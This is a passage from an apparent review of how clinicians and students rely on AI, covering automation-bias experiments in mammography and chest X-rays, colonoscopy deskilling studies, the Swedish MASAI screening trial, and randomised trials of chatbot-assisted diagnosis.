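GLAT's four questions on evaluation come closest to measuring reliance, but they mostly test knowledge of rules. A student who picks "compare it with the original paper" knows that she ought to check, but she may not do it in practice. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message also knew they ought to check. Accepting the AI's output is never the right answer to any of the four questions, so someone who distrusts everything a chatbot writes could get all four right and have a RAIR of zero.

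A moderate link between AI literacy and reliance is still plausible. Users who know that chatbots can invent facts have a reason to check, and GLAT scores predicted results in one AI-assisted task. A direct test would have people take GLAT and then a two-step experiment, to see whether higher scorers have a higher sum of RAIR and RSR. If the correlation were about 0.2, similar to the effect Jin and colleagues found, the study would need roughly 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would also need many cases per person, because someone with a true RSR of 0.6 will often score anywhere between 0.45 and 0.75 by chance if there are only ten cases in which she was right and the AI wrong. Without such a study, both a 20-hour AI course for doctors and a legal duty of AI literacy rest on an untested assumption about how knowledge affects behaviour.

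### Doctors and patients

The MAIRS-MS questionnaire covers medical students' readiness for AI in terms of cognition, ability, vision and ethics. It is a self-report scale, with the weaknesses that the studies above found in such scales. The performance-based tests have been used with university students, teachers and adult internet users. The sample closest to clinical practice was Jin and colleagues' group of 83 students with healthcare backgrounds, who read charts about teamwork and did not have to decide on a diagnosis or treatment. None of these tests has been validated on practising clinicians or patients.

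Adapting one of these tests for medicine would take more than changing the examples. Chart-reading skill predicted the students' results at least as well as GLAT did, and a doctor's medical knowledge probably matters in the same way, so a test for clinicians would have to measure AI literacy and medical knowledge separately. It would also need a mix of correct AI answers and wrong ones whose errors a competent doctor could notice. A test for patients would need a task in which they describe symptoms to a chatbot. The multiple-choice tests have no such task, so a patient could answer every GLAT question correctly and still forget to mention an important symptom.

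## Doctors reading images with AI: mammograms, chest X-rays and colonoscopy

Reading medical images suits the study of reliance on AI better than most clinical work does. The participants are practising doctors rather than crowd workers. The software is specialised for image recognition and is not an LLM. It gives a simple output, such as a category, a probability or a box around a suspicious patch, and researchers can check this output against an expert verdict or a tissue sample.

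### Planted errors on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale, BI-RADS, where a higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how far radiologists would follow a wrong category. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, taken between 2017 and 2019, with a suggested category for each. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers controlled which ones were right.

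The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. It was wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

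The most experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was right, but almost 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. For 12 mammograms, the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded two or three of these correctly on average. Very experienced radiologists averaged five or six, so even they got more than half wrong.

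Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to accept a category that was too high. On the study's measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, this kind of error leads to further tests for healthy women.

These figures show how much wrong suggestions hurt the radiologists' grading, but not how often an AI would make them. The pretend AI was wrong on 12 of the 40 mammograms (30%) because the researchers wanted enough errors to study. The figures also can't be used to calculate relative self-reliance (RSR), because they compare the radiologists' grades after right suggestions with their grades after wrong ones, not with their unaided grades. If those 12 mammograms were harder than the rest, the AI caused only part of the drop.

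A later experiment examined false-negative prompts, where the AI gives no warning about a mammogram that shows cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% with such prompts. Radiologists also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. So at least some of them missed cancers because they searched less carefully, not because they saw the cancer and deferred to the software. This is harder to correct by telling doctors to trust their own judgment.

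### Chest X-rays with a probability attached

Showing a probability instead of a category should help doctors see when the AI is unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this on chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. A revised version from August 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system.

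The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition on a list. It did not use the patient's clinical history, meaning vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes.

The radiologists read X-rays in four setups: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. They moved a slider to show how likely they thought each medical condition was, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of them (159) read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each setup. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four setups, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

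Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai.

CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet radiologists who saw its output did no better on average than those who didn't, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, brought their answers 4% closer to the specialists' verdict, which shows that the radiologists had useful information the AI lacked. A statistical combination of their unaided judgments and the AI's output would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

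Distrust does not obviously explain this. The radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output beforehand, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Their probabilities also moved 18% closer to CheXpert's when they could see its output.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's output improved the radiologists' answers when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved the answers of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the condition was absent. Even vague information should never hurt someone who weighs it correctly, so these losses must come from how the radiologists combined the AI's output with what they already knew.

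### Two errors in combining probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues describe this step with an equation. Let *q* be the radiologist's own probability, *p* her probability after seeing the AI's output, and *L* the strength of the AI's evidence, that is, how many times more common this output is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

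The weights *b* and *d* show how much she counts the AI's evidence and her own, respectively. Both equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Such a person also calculates *L* only among patients whose X-rays look the same to her, so that *L* includes only the information the AI adds.

The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight (*b* was 0.26 and *d* 0.88), and they treated its output as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Agarwal and colleagues call the first automation neglect and the second signal dependence neglect.

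To illustrate the two errors, suppose that 1,000 patients have an X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a shadow in 100 patients, half of whom have pneumonia. The AI gives each patient a probability of pneumonia of about 5%, 30% or 65%, and these probabilities are accurate on average.

| | AI shows 5% | AI shows 30% | AI shows 65% | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 0 | 60 (24 ill) | 40 (26 ill) | 100 (50 ill) |
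| Radiologist sees no shadow | 860 (44 ill) | 40 (6 ill) | 0 | 900 (50 ill) |
| All patients | 860 (44 ill) | 100 (30 ill) | 40 (26 ill) | 1,000 (100 ill) |

The radiologist sees a shadow and correctly estimates a 50% chance of pneumonia. The AI then shows 30%. Of the 60 patients with both a shadow and an AI output of 30%, 24 have pneumonia, so she should lower her estimate to 40%.

But if she treats the AI as an independent opinion, an output of 30% looks like evidence for pneumonia, because only 10% of all patients have it. The AI gives that output to 30 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 70 of the 900 without it, so the output is 3.86 times as common among those with pneumonia. Multiplying her even odds by 3.86 gives a probability of 79%. She has in effect counted the shadow twice, since the AI's output was above 10% largely because of the same shadow.

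If she also gives the AI too little weight, as the radiologists did, her odds rise by a factor of only 3.86^0.26, or 1.42. She ends up at 59%, which is still further from the correct 40% than her original 50%.

If she had allowed for the overlap but still given the AI too little weight, she would have moved from 50% to 47%, which is in the right direction but too small a change. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in general, a person whose only error is to under-weight the AI still gains from seeing its output, but someone who ignores the overlap can do worse. In the example, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from ignoring the overlap. Persuading doctors to trust the AI more could therefore make their answers worse unless they also learn to allow for what they and the AI have both seen.

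The radiologists' answers fit this account. When CheXpert's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although under Bayes' rule they should have lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap would move a person's estimate in the wrong direction, and in those cases the AI did make the radiologists' answers worse.

The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit an explanation that Agarwal and colleagues also considered, that fear of lawsuits made radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower one. However, the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and the equation describes the radiologists' answers but not what they were thinking.

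The under-weighting is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' findings because the two experiments measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted how often radiologists gave the right grade after seeing a planted error, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to a real system across all its outputs. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight in general and still follow it when it is wrong. The displays also differed. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a single category, which is easier to copy than the list of probabilities that Agarwal and colleagues used.

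### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If doctors combine the evidence badly, a hospital could give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases of possible airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, based on the AI's output. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis. When that cost was below about $100, the AI decided almost all cases. When it was very high, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. If the radiologists had followed Bayes' rule, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

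The calculation depends on the AI and on the doctors. CheXpert is seven years old and reads only the image, so a system that also used the clinical history would provide part of what the radiologists contributed. A more accurate system would probably decide more cases alone. The finding that doctors count shared evidence twice may hold for longer, because any AI that looks at the same image will share some evidence with them.

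Since 2023, researchers have mostly studied which radiologists benefit from AI. About 48% of them improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted the benefit. They also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. This fits the tests of AI literacy, in which judging the quality of one's own answers was a separate skill.

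### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The mammogram and X-ray experiments measured what doctors do while an AI is advising them. Another concern is deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after working with an automated aid. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling at four Polish centres.

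In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. The centres introduced ENDO-AID, an Olympus system that marks suspected polyps on the screen, in November and December 2021. They were taking part in a randomised trial, so the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

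Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the AI system arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after that, while the doctors were getting used to the system. All 19 doctors had completed their training and done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
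|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), but these were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest fall.

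### What else could explain the drop

The doctors' working conditions differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second.

Patients who come off a waiting list may have fewer adenomas than those doctors see first. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones.

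Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they could adjust only for what had been recorded. The records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients. They also did not show how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether a busier schedule made them hurry.

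Chance may have played a part too. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as would be expected if their first three months had been unusually good. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible causes. The study had no comparison group of similar centres without AI over the same months, which would have separated these causes from the effect of the AI.

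The results with AI switched on also raise doubts. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, as it did.

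Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that AI looks good in randomised trials partly because doctors in those trials do worse on the days without it. If so, some of the benefit in the pooled analysis isn't real. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues also consider it unlikely that such experienced doctors' skills would change much in so short a period. They use this argument to rule out other changes over time, but it applies equally to a loss of skill through AI.

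They propose an explanation closer to inattention. They suppose that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible, when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, and another in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected computer support. This resembles the reduced searching in the eye-tracking study of mammograms. Inattention would matter to patients as much as lost skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

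Krzysztof Budzyń and Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, wrote in a comment quoted by Scimex that it was the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling and should temper enthusiasm for rapid adoption. The study's design does not support so strong a conclusion, although his call to consider unintended consequences is reasonable either way. In their paper, Budzyń and colleagues write only that AI "might" reduce detection, and they ask for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in random order.

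### Later colonoscopy studies

Newer studies have not found the same drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor performed colonoscopies before using Medtronic's AI system GI Genius, while using it, and after the researchers had removed it. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

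| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Once it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were not significantly different from those at the start. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep the improvement, but the AI apparently did not teach them to do better without it.

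In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp of 5 mm or more after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for finding an adenoma was 0.69, which is below that interval. The Norwegian study therefore found no significant difference, and it is also evidence against a fall as large as the Polish one among experienced doctors, at least for polyps of this size.

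It provides weaker evidence about very small growths, which it did not count, and about beginners, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the AI. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland suggests that any extra growths missed there may have been small. Every doctor went through the three stages in the same order, so changes over time could have affected these results too.

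A Japanese study came closer to the Polish arrangement, in which doctors alternated between working with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers compared 2,356 patients from each group, matched on their characteristics. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas stayed good, and the weaker ones did not change significantly.

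The study covered one hospital and left out examinations by novices, but three years is a better test of gradual skill loss than three months. Together with the Norwegian results, it makes a general loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely, though a temporary loss of attention at some centres remains possible. Trainees who have never worked without AI may fail to develop the skill at all, but none of these studies followed such a group.

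### The Swedish screening trial

The experiments with planted errors show that radiologists can do badly when AI misleads them, but the people running a screening programme also need to know how many cancers it finds and misses overall. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, measured this in 105,934 women.

In standard screening, two breast radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, as Lund University describes it, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read those at lower risk while two read those at higher risk. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. According to Femtech Insider, the system was ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara.

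ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. If every mammogram in the standard group needed two readings, a 44% cut leaves about 1.12 readings per mammogram with AI, so roughly one in eight would have gone to two radiologists.

Detecting more cancers does not by itself show that AI-supported screening is safe, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm and screening may still have missed others. The final results therefore cover interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports this part of the trial, which was designed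 to show that the AI-supported method was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin.

It met that test, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). According to epocrates, sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was higher with AI than the 73.8% in the standard group (p = 0.031). It also reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so the rate of false alarms did not rise.

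ecancer reported the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial is good evidence that the AI-supported method misses no more cancers than two radiologists do, give or take the margin, but it hasn't shown that it misses fewer.

The radiologists in MASAI may still have been prone to automation bias. The trial compared whole screening methods and was not designed to measure how a radiologist responds to a wrong mark or a falsely low score. Some may have searched less carefully when the score was low, as in the eye-tracking study. If so, the cancers they missed as a result were too few to outweigh the benefits. One reason may be that a working system makes far fewer errors than the pretend one in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment,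 where 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong.

The workflow also followed only half of Agarwal and colleagues' advice. It used the AI to decide where radiologists should spend their time, but it showed them the AI's marks too, and the chest X-ray results suggest that readers may do better without such help. MASAI can't show which feature produced the gain, because both were used for the women in the AI group. Testing this would require another group of women, whose mammograms the AI sorts but radiologists read without seeing its marks.

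## Doctors using a chatbot for diagnosis: small gains, and what training adds

A doctor using a chatbot has more to do than one reading an image with AI. She has to decide which facts to type, what to ask and how much of the reply to believe, and at each step she can lose some of the benefit of a good model. Several randomised trials have compared people with and without a chatbot on vignettes, which are written cases used in place of real patients.

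### GPT-4 as an aid to 50 doctors

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 improved the diagnostic reasoning of 50 US doctors. They collected the data between 29 November and 29 December 2023. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so the scores are from a test of an old model.

The study included 26 fully trained doctors and 24 residents, who were still training in a specialty. Most worked in internal medicine. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and the other half had only the usual resources. The researchers did not train the doctors to write prompts, and 14 of the 50 had never used an LLM or had used one only once.

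The six vignettes came from a set of 105 that a 1994 study had used to test diagnostic software. Each described a real patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers also removed terms that would give away the diagnosis, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash.

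For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two points for the supporting findings, the opposing findings, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The score therefore depends more on the reasoning than on the final diagnosis, and a doctor who chose the wrong disease could still earn most of the points.

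The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large gain is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Doctors with GPT-4 were not significantly faster either.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, which the researchers had not expected. They ran each vignette through the model three times, using a prompt they had written and refined themselves. GPT-4 therefore still had a careful user who gave it the whole case, so the comparison is partly between two ways of using the model. Clinicians had also already done much of the diagnostic work by interviewing the patient and summarising what mattered. Goh and colleagues warn against treating the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

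The scoring may also have widened the gap. Missing findings earned no points. A model can easily fill in every box, while doctors spent a median of about nine minutes on each case and may have left some answers incomplete.

A trial of treatment decisions at the same three institutions found a clearer gain. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about testing and treatment for five vignettes between November 2023 and April 2024. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. This gain lies within the diagnostic trial's interval, so the two results are compatible. The extra time makes the cause of the gain less certain, because doctors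 who think about a case for longer may do better even without GPT-4.

### Why the assisted doctors scored below the model

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors' prompts were weaker than the researchers'. The quality of an LLM's answer depends on the task description, the context and the instructions, and the doctors had to work these out themselves.

Doctors may also have used the chatbot like a search engine. A doctor might ask what causes a lacy rash and receive a correct list, but never give GPT-4 the laboratory results that would have narrowed it down. The reply would then be no better than a reference site's.

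Doctors may also have dismissed a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 because it contradicted their first impression. That would be under-reliance in the strict sense, and better prompts would not fix it.

If weak prompts or search-engine use were to blame, GPT-4's replies in the chats would score well below 92%. If the doctors dismissed good suggestions, the replies would score well but the doctors' answers would differ from them. The researchers saved the chats, but the paper reports only that all 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot. This shows that they did not ignore it altogether, but does not distinguish between the three explanations. The doctors also did not record a diagnosis before they consulted GPT-4, so nobody can calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR). *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise treats poor prompting, attachment to an early diagnosis and dismissal of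 correct suggestions as untested hypotheses.

The results by experience are very weak evidence that skill matters. Doctors who already used an LLM more than once a month gained an estimated five points from GPT-4, while the others lost half a point. But the interval for the experienced users runs from −7 to 16, so their gain could easily be due to chance.

Researchers tried to close this gap by making doctors less responsible for writing good prompts. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, used a custom version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician. The other obvious remedy is to train doctors to use an ordinary chatbot well.

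### Trained doctors in Pakistan

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan, 58 of whom completed it. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and used GPT-4o, a newer model than the one Goh and colleagues used. The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and the marking scheme was very similar to the US trial's.

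Every participant had taken a course first. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes at least ten hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS, the Lahore university that led the research, says the training lasted 20 hours and also covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong.

Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

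The trial was not designed to test the course, so it cannot show whether the course explains the difference between this result and the two-point gain in the US. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists the training as an entry condition for all participants. The doctors without GPT-4o were therefore trained too, and they used resources such as PubMed and Google without its AI summaries. The 27.5 points measure what access to an LLM adds for trained doctors.

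Measuring the effect of the course would take four groups, made up of trained and untrained doctors, each with and without the LLM. The value of training for LLM use would be

$$(\text{trained with LLM} - \text{trained without}) - (\text{untrained with LLM} - \text{untrained without})$$

The Pakistani trial measured only how much a chatbot helped doctors who had been trained to use it. The two-point gain in Goh and colleagues' trial can't serve as the comparison figure for untrained doctors, because the trials also differed in the model, the graders and the doctors' background.

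Lower scores without an LLM may also explain the larger gain in Pakistan. Doctors there scored 43% without an LLM and 71% with one, compared with 74% and 76% in the US. The scores with an LLM were similar, so most of the contrast between the trials comes from the scores without one, and a group that starts at 43% has far more room to improve than one that starts at 74%. The comparison is rough because one trial reports means and the other medians, but it gives no sign that trained doctors ended up with better answers than untrained ones.

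The course also did not close the gap between the doctors and the model. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it (95% interval 5.5 to 17.5). If weak prompting fully explained this gap, the training should have narrowed it more, unless the training was ineffective.

Copying the model every time would also have led to worse results in some cases. LUMS reports that the doctors outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A doctor who could recognize these cases would do better than the model. The trial does not show whether the course helped doctors do this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examines that question separately by planting errors in the advice.

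In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a 2026 study of 326 doctors from 39 countries, participants scored higher on a test of clinical decisions when they used AI after a tailored course than they had at the start. But the study had no comparison group, so the gain could have come from the course, the AI or having taken a similar test before. Participation was also voluntary, so the study probably attracted doctors who were already keen on AI.

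### Students and unfamiliar diseases

The people with the least experience gained the most. Between January and March 2025, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues gave 68 medical students at Marburg University in Germany three vignettes about diseases of the joints and immune system (*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 2026). Students using GPT-4o named the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who had only ordinary resources such as Google.

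Two possible explanations for the US result, poor prompts and incomplete case descriptions, could not apply to this trial. The researchers supplied a standard prompt and told the students to enter the complete case, and staff made them do it again if anything was missing. As in the two-step experiment, students in the LLM group gave a diagnosis before they saw the model's.

The results differed sharply by disease:

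| Correct diagnosis | Students without LLM | GPT-4o's top suggestion | Students with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 0% | at least 97% | 85.3% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 55.9% | 17.6% | 52.9% |
| Lupus | 41.2% | at least 97% | 94.1% |

The students' lupus figures are derived from the totals because the paper repeats the overall percentages for that case, apparently by mistake. GPT-4o's figures for lupus and for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, are derived from its total of 73 correct answers in 102 runs.

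The arithmetic of reliance explains why the gain was so uneven. Let *A* be the percentage of cases in which only the AI is right and *H* the percentage in which only the person is right. The AI then changes the person's score by

$$A \times \text{RAIR} - H \times (1 - \text{RSR})$$

percentage points, where RSR is relative self-reliance, provided she changes nothing when the two are both right or both wrong. For a student facing granulomatosis with polyangiitis, *A* is close to 100 and *H* close to zero. She has no right answer to lose, and every piece of good advice she accepts raises her score. A specialist who already recognises most such cases has a small *A*, and a larger *H* if the model makes mistakes.

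Rheumatoid arthritis is much more common, but the students diagnosed it less accurately after consulting GPT-4o. Of the 34 students in the LLM group, 25 had the right diagnosis beforehand and 18 had it afterwards. The patient was a 20-year-old woman who had had symptoms for four months, and GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before age 16. The number of students who chose that diagnosis rose from one to 13. Two students asked the chatbot about the age limit and kept their correct answer.

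Roemer and colleagues stress that assisted students did better overall than GPT-4o alone, at 77.5% against 71.6%. The table shows that this advantage came from rheumatoid arthritis, on which students gave 18 right answers and the model 6. On the two diseases that GPT-4o recognised, students gave 61 right answers and the model 67. When the model's top suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was rarely among its others, so the students had to supply it themselves. They beat the model because they accepted most of its advice on unfamiliar diseases and rejected some of it on a familiar one. With only three cases, a different choice of diseases could have reversed the ranking.

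Students rejected right advice and ended up wrong in 8 of 73 cases (11%). So people sometimes dismiss right advice even when the prompt is good, and experienced doctors may well do so more often. Roemer and colleagues put over-reliance at 8 of 29 cases (28%), which is low by the traditional definition. The students gave 23 wrong final answers, and if eight of those came after right advice, the other 15 came after wrong advice, which is 52% of the 29 cases. The published count seems to include only students who gave up a right answer.

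Before the students used GPT-4o, those who were more confident were more often right. The researchers found no such link afterwards, but they had too few students to rule one out.

A study of rare blood diseases suggests that the pattern extends to doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases, first alone and then with an LLM's list of candidates. Blood specialists did significantly better than the less experienced doctors when working alone, but the differences were no longer significant after everyone had seen the list. With only seven doctors per level, this doesn't prove that the groups had become equal, but it fits the idea that a list of candidates helps most when a doctor would not have thought of the disease.

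### When people and AI do better together

The trials can be compared with a much larger body of research on people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The meta-analysis expresses results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

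People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. When sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

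The chatbot trials mostly follow the same pattern:

| Trial | Model | Without LLM | With LLM | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Pakistani trial, 58 trained doctors | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Roemer and colleagues, 68 students | GPT-4o | 32% | 77.5% | 72% |

In both trials with doctors, the model alone did better than the doctors, whether or not they used it. The students are the exception, for the reason given above. The percentages in different rows measure different things because the students' score counts only the top diagnosis.

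The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and a slight, uncertain gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). Diagnosis is closer to a choice, while a treatment plan has some features of a creation task, which may partly explain why GPT-4 helped more with treatment decisions. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

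Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases with no practice, and only ten studies told participants in any condition what the right answer had been. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the right answers, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants saw both, the combination tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), although the interval includes zero.

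None of the 74 studies directly compared groups with and without this feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the finding. If the finding holds, an AI course for doctors should include many practice cases that show the correct diagnosis after each one. Everyday clinical work is a poor substitute because a doctor may not learn for weeks, or ever, whether her diagnosis was right.

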